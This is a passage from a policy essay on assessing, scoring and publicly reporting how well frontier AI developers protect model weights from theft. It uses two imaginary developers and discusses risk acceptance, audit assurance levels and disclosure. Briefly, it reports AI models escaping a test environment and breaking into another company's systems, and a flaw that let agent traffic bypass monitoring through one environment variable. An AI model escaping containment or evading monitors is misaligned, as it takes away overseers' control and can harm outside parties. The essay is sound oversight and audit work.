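The new policy comes closer to a formal risk acceptance. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that explains whether and why the benefits of its models justify the risks, and two identifiable officers must approve it. This resembles a federal authorization, except that Anthropic authorizes itself and doesn't have to list its security gaps measure by measure.

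### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve developer safety policies and found that nine include conditions for halting deployment (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Some policies also contain exceptions that let the company continue.

Anthropic's original exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a catastrophe. The second version was much broader, according to Williams and Freund. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

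OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a similar clause with more conditions. To lower its safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that a competitor has developed or released a dangerous model without comparable ones, and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 is vaguer. It states that whether the company adopts its protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

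Meta includes the comparison with other developers' models in its thresholds. In the passage that METR quotes, Meta considers how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model might stay below the threshold because people could already do the same harm with another developer's model.

The argument behind these clauses can be correct for one company and still lead to a bad result for everyone. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, and thieves have an independent 40 percent chance of stealing each one within a year.

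| Developers that cut their own chance of theft to 5 percent | Chance that thieves steal at least one model |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| One | 88% |
| All five | 23% |

If one developer greatly improves its security, the chance of a theft from at least one of the five falls by only about four percentage points, so a developer can reasonably say that its own gap makes little difference. But if all five reason this way, the chance stays at 92 percent. The argument also fails if the developer's model is much more capable than the others, because thieves would then gain something they couldn't get elsewhere.

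Conversely, Anthropic's current policy commits it to match its competitors' overall level of protection, delaying its own work if necessary, when every competitor with a similarly capable model can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks. Anthropic also commits to delay if it has a clear lead and can't yet make such a case itself. Both commitments apply only to highly capable models and depend on evidence about competitors that may be hard to get.

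None of these clauses should change the verdict on a RAND item, because a competitor's weak security does not make the developer's own any stronger.

### Scoring accepted and waived items

Suppose a developer meets 34 of the 40 new SL3 measures. It has accepted the risk of three gaps, and a customer has waived assessment of the other three measures. The developer gets a perfect score despite these six unresolved measures, whether the assessor counts them as met (40 out of 40) or removes them from the list (34 out of 34).

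The assessor should instead report 34 measures met, three unmet with the risk accepted, and three not assessed. The true total is between 34 and 37 out of 40. Under the weakest-link rule, the developer stays below SL3.

An entry for an accepted gap might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Item and verdict | SL3 honeypots: unmet |
| Decision | Risk accepted |
| Signatory | Chief security officer, by name |
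| Reason | In five trials, other alarms alerted the security team within ten minutes |
| Condition | Those alarms stay on, and the team tests them every month |
| Expiry | June 1, 2027, or as soon as the weights move to another network |
| Earlier acceptances | None |

If the only reason given is "cost" or "business need", the assessor should record that, because readers can learn a good deal from it. The public version can leave out details that would help a thief, but an outside reviewer should see the full entry.

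The signatory also needs to see all the accepted gaps together, because two gaps may be dangerous only in combination. A federal official authorizes a whole system, which makes such a combination harder to overlook. A developer whose managers each sign for one gap could miss it.

Repeated short renewals can obscure how long a gap has been open. In the earlier example of three attack paths, a developer without a second approval for full copies of the weights had a 21.8 percent annual chance of theft. If it accepts that gap for six months and renews the acceptance three times, the gap stays open for two years, and the chance of theft over that period is about 39 percent. The report should therefore give the date when the assessor first found the gap and flag any acceptance renewed more than once. A second renewal should also require a more senior signatory.

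If the developer changes its own standard between assessments, the report should show the result under both versions. Otherwise, a narrower standard could look like better security.

### Whether a good acceptance should earn credit

Many security professionals would find these rules too harsh. No organization can remove every risk, and the US federal process expects officials to accept some. If a security team studies its system and finds that honeypots would add almost nothing, spending the money elsewhere may protect the weights better. CMMC counts some documented exceptions as MET. A developer that gets no credit for careful reasoning may also be tempted to hide a gap or argue that the item doesn't apply.

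This is a good reason to recognize the decision but not to change the verdict, because signing an acceptance doesn't make the weights harder to steal. If accepting a risk earned the same credit as implementing a safeguard, a developer could complete SL3 by signing documents. Developers would have the most incentive to do this for expensive measures, which include some of the most important, such as a more secure building.

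A developer with a strong case can first propose a substitute for an item or show that the item doesn't apply. Risk acceptance is for the gaps that remain after the developer has tried both.

The assessor can still give credit for the reasoning by adding an independent reviewer's opinion to the entry. For the developer above, the entry might read, "The developer accepted three gaps. The reviewer agrees with the decisions on honeypots and the risk register but disagrees with the one on red-teaming." A customer who trusts the reviewer could then worry less about two of the gaps, even though all three requirements remain unmet.

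## Two developers scored under every rule, and how to report the result

Two new imaginary developers, A and B, show how much the choice of scoring rule matters. Both meet every SL1 and SL2 measure and 36 of the 40 measures new at SL3. They share three gaps:

- Both have decoy files, but no alert reached the security team when the assessor opened one, so neither has effective honeypots.
- Both sweep their premises for unauthorized devices every three months instead of every month.
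- Both have 1,000 employees and a security team of 46. RAND's minimum for a company of that size is 5 percent of headcount, so each needs 50.

Only the fourth gap differs. B has no risk register. At A, 18 researchers can run any code they like on the weights, with no limit on how much data they take out, so A fails the SL3 measure on interfaces to the weights.

The number of researchers matters because anyone with unlimited output can in effect copy the weights, and RAND lets at most 20 people make copies. If A gave the same access to 60 researchers, it would also fail the measure on sensitive interactions, for a total of five gaps.

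### The results

For the point score, the assessor has made 15 of the 40 measures worth five points each, ten worth three and the other 15 worth one, for a total of 120. The interface measure is worth five points and each of the other gaps one, so A loses eight points and B loses four.

| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Simple count | 36 of 40 (90%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Points | 112 of 120 (93.3%) | 116 of 120 (96.7%) |
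| Weakest link | SL2 | SL2 |
| At least 80%, with one-point gaps only | Refused | SL2 with a provisional SL3 plan |
| Attack paths | An insider route is open | No route open from these gaps alone |

The two developers tie under the count and the weakest-link rule, and their point scores differ by only four out of 120. If the assessor has an independent 2 percent chance of wrongly failing each measure that a developer meets, those mistakes alone would typically shift the difference between the two scores by about four points.

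Giving the interface more points wouldn't solve the problem. A would fall below 80 percent on points alone only if the interface measure were worth more than 25 points, five times the current maximum. A fails the fourth rule only because that rule also bars any gap worth more than one point.

A researcher at A, or a criminal who has taken over the researcher's account, could copy the weights today through the fourth gap alone. Working honeypots probably wouldn't help, because someone who already has access has no reason to open a decoy. At B, a thief would still have to get past safeguards that the assessor tested and found working, although the assessor may have missed a route.

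Suppose A fixes its three smaller gaps but leaves the interface unchanged. It would then meet 39 of the 40 measures, or 97.5 percent, against B's 90 percent, but a researcher could still steal the weights.

### How partial credit hides A's gap

Suppose A has four interfaces to the weights and has restricted three of them. An assessor who allowed partial credit might grade the interface measure as 75 percent met. A would then lose 1.25 points for it instead of five:

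(120 − 1.25 − 3) / 120 ≈ 96.5 percent

That is almost the same as B's 96.7 percent. On a simple count, A would overtake B, with 36.75 measures to B's 36. Yet the weights are no harder to steal, because the 18 researchers use the fourth interface.

Partial credit could also defeat the bar on serious gaps. If A had restricted four of five interfaces, it would lose one point for the measure, and someone applying the rule carelessly could treat this as a one-point gap and pass A. The bar should therefore depend on how many points the measure is worth, not how many the developer lost.

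### Which result suits which decision

| Decision | Result to use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Can the developer put a new model on these systems? | Level required by its policy, plus attack paths | Neither can if the policy requires full SL3; B can if it accepts a provisional plan |
| Does the developer pass a regulator's threshold? | Weakest link, or 80% with a list of gaps that can't wait | Both fail the first; B passes the second |
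| Has security improved since last year? | Points, with the list of gaps | Compare each developer with its own earlier score |
| What should the developer fix first? | Attack paths | A should start with the interface |

**Release conditions.** The weights are at risk as soon as they arrive on the system, so a developer should not proceed while any route to them is open, regardless of its score. Developer A could quickly close its open route by withdrawing the 18 researchers' access. Its remaining interfaces would all be restricted, so it would meet 37 of the 40 measures and qualify for a provisional plan. It could build safer research tools afterward, which might take months.

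**Regulatory thresholds.** A regulator needs a rule that different assessors would apply in the same way and that a developer can challenge. Mitch and colleagues sketch an industry scheme that would list certified developers in a public registry and could decertify those that fall short. A regulator would struggle to justify decertification, or the fines in their proposed government regime, with one assessor's drawing of the attack paths. But the regulator can use such drawings beforehand to decide which gaps are urgent, and then publish a list of those gaps.

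**Progress.** If A closed its interface gap and B wrote a risk register, each would gain one measure on a simple count. Under the points rule, A would gain five points and B one, which is closer to the value of the work. Scores can be compared from year to year only if the list of measures and their weights stay the same.

**Repairs.** B's four gaps are each worth one point and none opens a route, so neither method gives an order for fixing them. B can reasonably start with the risk register, which it could write in a few weeks, while it hires people for the team.

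### A report format and a sample finding

According to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, an audit report should give the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions, the reasoning behind them and any recommendations. A report on a RAND level also needs to explain what the gaps do. The finding on A could begin like this:

> On December 1, 2026, A met every SL1 and SL2 measure and 36 of the 40 measures new at SL3. It does not meet SL3. One of the four gaps allows eighteen researchers, or anyone who takes over one of their accounts, to copy the full weights. The assessors found no route to the weights through the other three gaps.

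The rest of the report would give the details:

| Entry | Finding for A |
|---|---|
| Highest level fully met | SL2 |
| Status at the next level | 36 of 40 SL3 measures met: 35 as written and one by substitute; 112 of 120 points |
| Gap that opens a path alone | Research interface with no output limit |
| Gaps that open no known path | Honeypots, monthly device sweeps, size of the security team |
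| Substitute accepted | A vulnerable management service is off until A can update it on January 20, 2027 |
| Plans with dates | Withdraw the researchers' access by December 8; start monthly sweeps by February 1; hire four people by May 15 |
| Risk accepted | Honeypots, by the chief security officer (named), until June 1, 2027 |
| Disputed judgment | One assessor thought the interface gap also left A without two independent security layers, which would make the count 35 of 40; a third person ruled against this |
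| Scope | Both data centers, every copy of the weights and all four interfaces; A has no on-premises customers |
| Evidence seen | Configurations, 12 months of logs, 31 interviews, and a test in which a researcher's account sent out 50GB of dummy data |
| Confidence | Moderate |
| Expiry | May 31, 2027, or sooner if A moves the weights, adds an interface or discovers a breach |

The report should include the disputed judgment even though A is at SL2 either way. Each of RAND's layers should hold when all the others have failed, and it is fair to ask what still holds against a researcher who can copy everything. A reader who agrees with the first assessor can adjust the count.

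The evidence entry should also list what the assessors asked for and didn't get. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without good reason, which for a RAND item means giving no credit.

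A single expiry date is a compromise, because some findings go out of date faster than others. A's security team will probably be about the same size in six months, but an engineer could remove an output limit today. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking things that change slowly, such as an organization's general security posture, once or twice a year, reviewing major changes when they happen, and monitoring configurations continuously. They also want a finding to lapse automatically when its assumptions no longer hold.

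Such a change can be as small as editing one environment variable, a setting that programs read when they run. In METR's three-week assessment of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, Charnock and colleagues describe a flaw that let agent traffic bypass the monitoring entirely if someone changed one such variable. Findings can also become too harsh once a developer fixes the flaws they describe. Anthropic fixed another of the bugs less than 24 hours after METR identified it.

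### What A could and could not say in public

The finding would support some public claims and not others:

| Claim | Does the finding support it? |
|---|---|
| "Independent assessors found that we met all SL1 and SL2 measures" | Yes, with the date and scope |
| "We have 90 percent of the measures new at SL3" | Yes, but it misleads readers unless A also discloses that a serious gap remains |
| "Our security is generally aligned with SL3" | No |
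| "We protect our weights against criminal groups and insiders" | No |
| "We are highly protected against most attackers" | No |
| "Nobody has ever stolen our weights" | No |

The third claim takes its wording from Google DeepMind's framework. AI Lab Watch notes that the framework recommends security "generally aligned with" levels from SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do. The phrase fits A poorly, even though A has 90 percent of the new measures, because SL3 is supposed to stop insiders and 18 of A's insiders can take the weights. B could make the same claim more credibly if it also disclosed that four gaps remain.

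The fourth claim resembles commitments that some developers have made, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A criminal who takes over a researcher's account gets the same access as the researcher, which weakens any argument by A that it at least keeps out criminals.

That is also a problem for the fifth claim, which is close to Anthropic's description of its ASL-3 standard. In addition, the assessors checked measures and routes but didn't estimate what share of all attackers would fail, so even B's finding wouldn't prove this claim.

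As for the last claim, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That is weak evidence about any one company because intruders can go unnoticed for years. A's assessors also looked at only 12 months of logs.

Developer A could also mislead people by advertising an excellent review of its public API, which doesn't cover how researchers reach the weights. Brundage and colleagues call this error a "boundary mismatch".

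### Stating confidence separately from the score

A score describes what the assessors found, but not how hard they looked or how much they took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe those two things. AAL numbers are independent of RAND's SL numbers, so a developer can be at SL2 with confidence AAL-1.

| Level | Typical work | Rough cost | What auditors could still miss |
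|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | A few weeks to a few months; API access and some internal information; heavy reliance on the company's statements | $300,000 to $600,000 | Differences between documents and actual practice |
| AAL-2: moderate | Months; internal records, interviews across several teams and direct testing | $1 million or more | Problems in areas they didn't sample; deliberate concealment |
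| AAL-3: high | Years; authority to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4: very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections and hardware checks | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways to evade inspection |

The paper calls its cost estimates very uncertain. In January 2026, it described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible. It recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

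An AAL-1 audit is probably too weak to support a RAND level. Testing a model through its API reveals very little about who can copy its weights. Most of RAND's measures concern internal practice, and AAL-1 auditors largely rely on what the company tells them about it. AAL-2 auditors should be able to detect basic failures of security controls.

Confidence can also differ between findings in the same report. One test proved A's interface gap when a researcher's account sent out 50GB and nothing stopped it. That finding would be solid even in a three-week assessment. The finding that B has no open route is much harder to establish, because it depends on every part of B's systems that the assessors didn't examine. If both assessments were at AAL-1, readers could rely on the finding about A but should be cautious about the one about B.

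Combining confidence and score into one number would be a mistake. Suppose someone reduced A's 93.3 percent by a tenth because assessors spent months there, and B's 96.7 percent by a fifth because they spent only three weeks. A would get 84 percent and B 77 percent. A would rank higher only because assessors had examined it more closely, even though they had found an open route to its weights.

The US defense department attached confidence labels to contractors' scores. Under a clause in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), a self-assessment received "Low", a government assessment that consisted of reviewing documents and talking to the contractor received "Medium", and the fullest government assessment received "High". The compliance vendor PreVeil reports that self-assessment under this clause ended in February 2026, and that contractors now meet their assessment obligations through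 CMMC. The labels are still a useful precedent, particularly the idea that reading documents, however thoroughly, isn't enough for high confidence.

### Publishing the result without helping thieves

Developers have good reason to keep some findings private. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that details of how a company protects its models from theft, or tests those protections, could expose weaknesses. It also notes that developers may be reluctant to publish evidence that their safeguards are inadequate. When a developer publishes nothing, an outsider can't easily tell which of these motives explains it.

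Current practice suggests that many companies could publish more. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on what they had disclosed, and weight security had the lowest average score of any commitment, at 22.9 percent. Yet each indicator was met by at least one company, so each disclosure was possible on its own. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) later found that eight of 13 companies disclosed measures to prevent unauthorized copying or release of their main model's weights. Both studies measured what companies disclosed, not how secure they were.

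The assessor can decide what to publish by asking how each detail would help a thief. A thief couldn't steal weights just by learning that B has no risk register, or that its security team is four people short. But an intruder who knew that B's honeypots didn't work could explore its network with less fear of discovery, and a spy who knew the date of the next sweep for hidden devices could remove one the day before.

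A's interface gap is the hardest case. Keeping the gap secret does little to stop the 18 researchers, who already know what their tools can do, but it helps prevent outsiders from working out whose accounts to attack. Since A can withdraw the access in a day, the assessor could give A a deadline of perhaps two weeks and publish a description of the gap once A has closed it.

If A does nothing, the assessor should take the finding to someone who can order a fix. Charnock and colleagues recommend going first to a named senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body. In exceptional cases the assessor would go to a government body, although this may be hard to arrange while assessments are voluntary.

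Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the board, the relevant executives and sometimes regulators. Other employees and relevant government bodies could get a lightly redacted version, and the public could get a standard summary that the auditor has confirmed as fair. For weight security, the employees' version should leave out any unfixed way for an insider to steal the weights, since employees could use it.

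The developer shouldn't have the final say over the summary. METR and Redwood Research conducted an investigation at OpenAI under an agreement that let the company redact any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. Charnock and colleagues recommend narrower redaction rights. The evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction was material to the conclusions. They cite a similar proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, which would let a developer remove security-sensitive information but not findings that were merely unfavorable.

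That distinction works less well for weight security than for other subjects, because almost every unfavorable finding about weights is also security-sensitive. A developer acting within the rule could redact nearly everything that mattered. The contract should therefore list some facts that the developer can never remove:

- the highest level it fully meets
- the number of gaps at the next level, and whether any of them opens a route to the weights by itself
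- the scope, assurance level and expiry date
- whether the redactions affect the conclusions.

The public summary can omit the second fact only until the short deadline passes. Otherwise, a developer could keep its most serious gap out of the summary by never fixing it.
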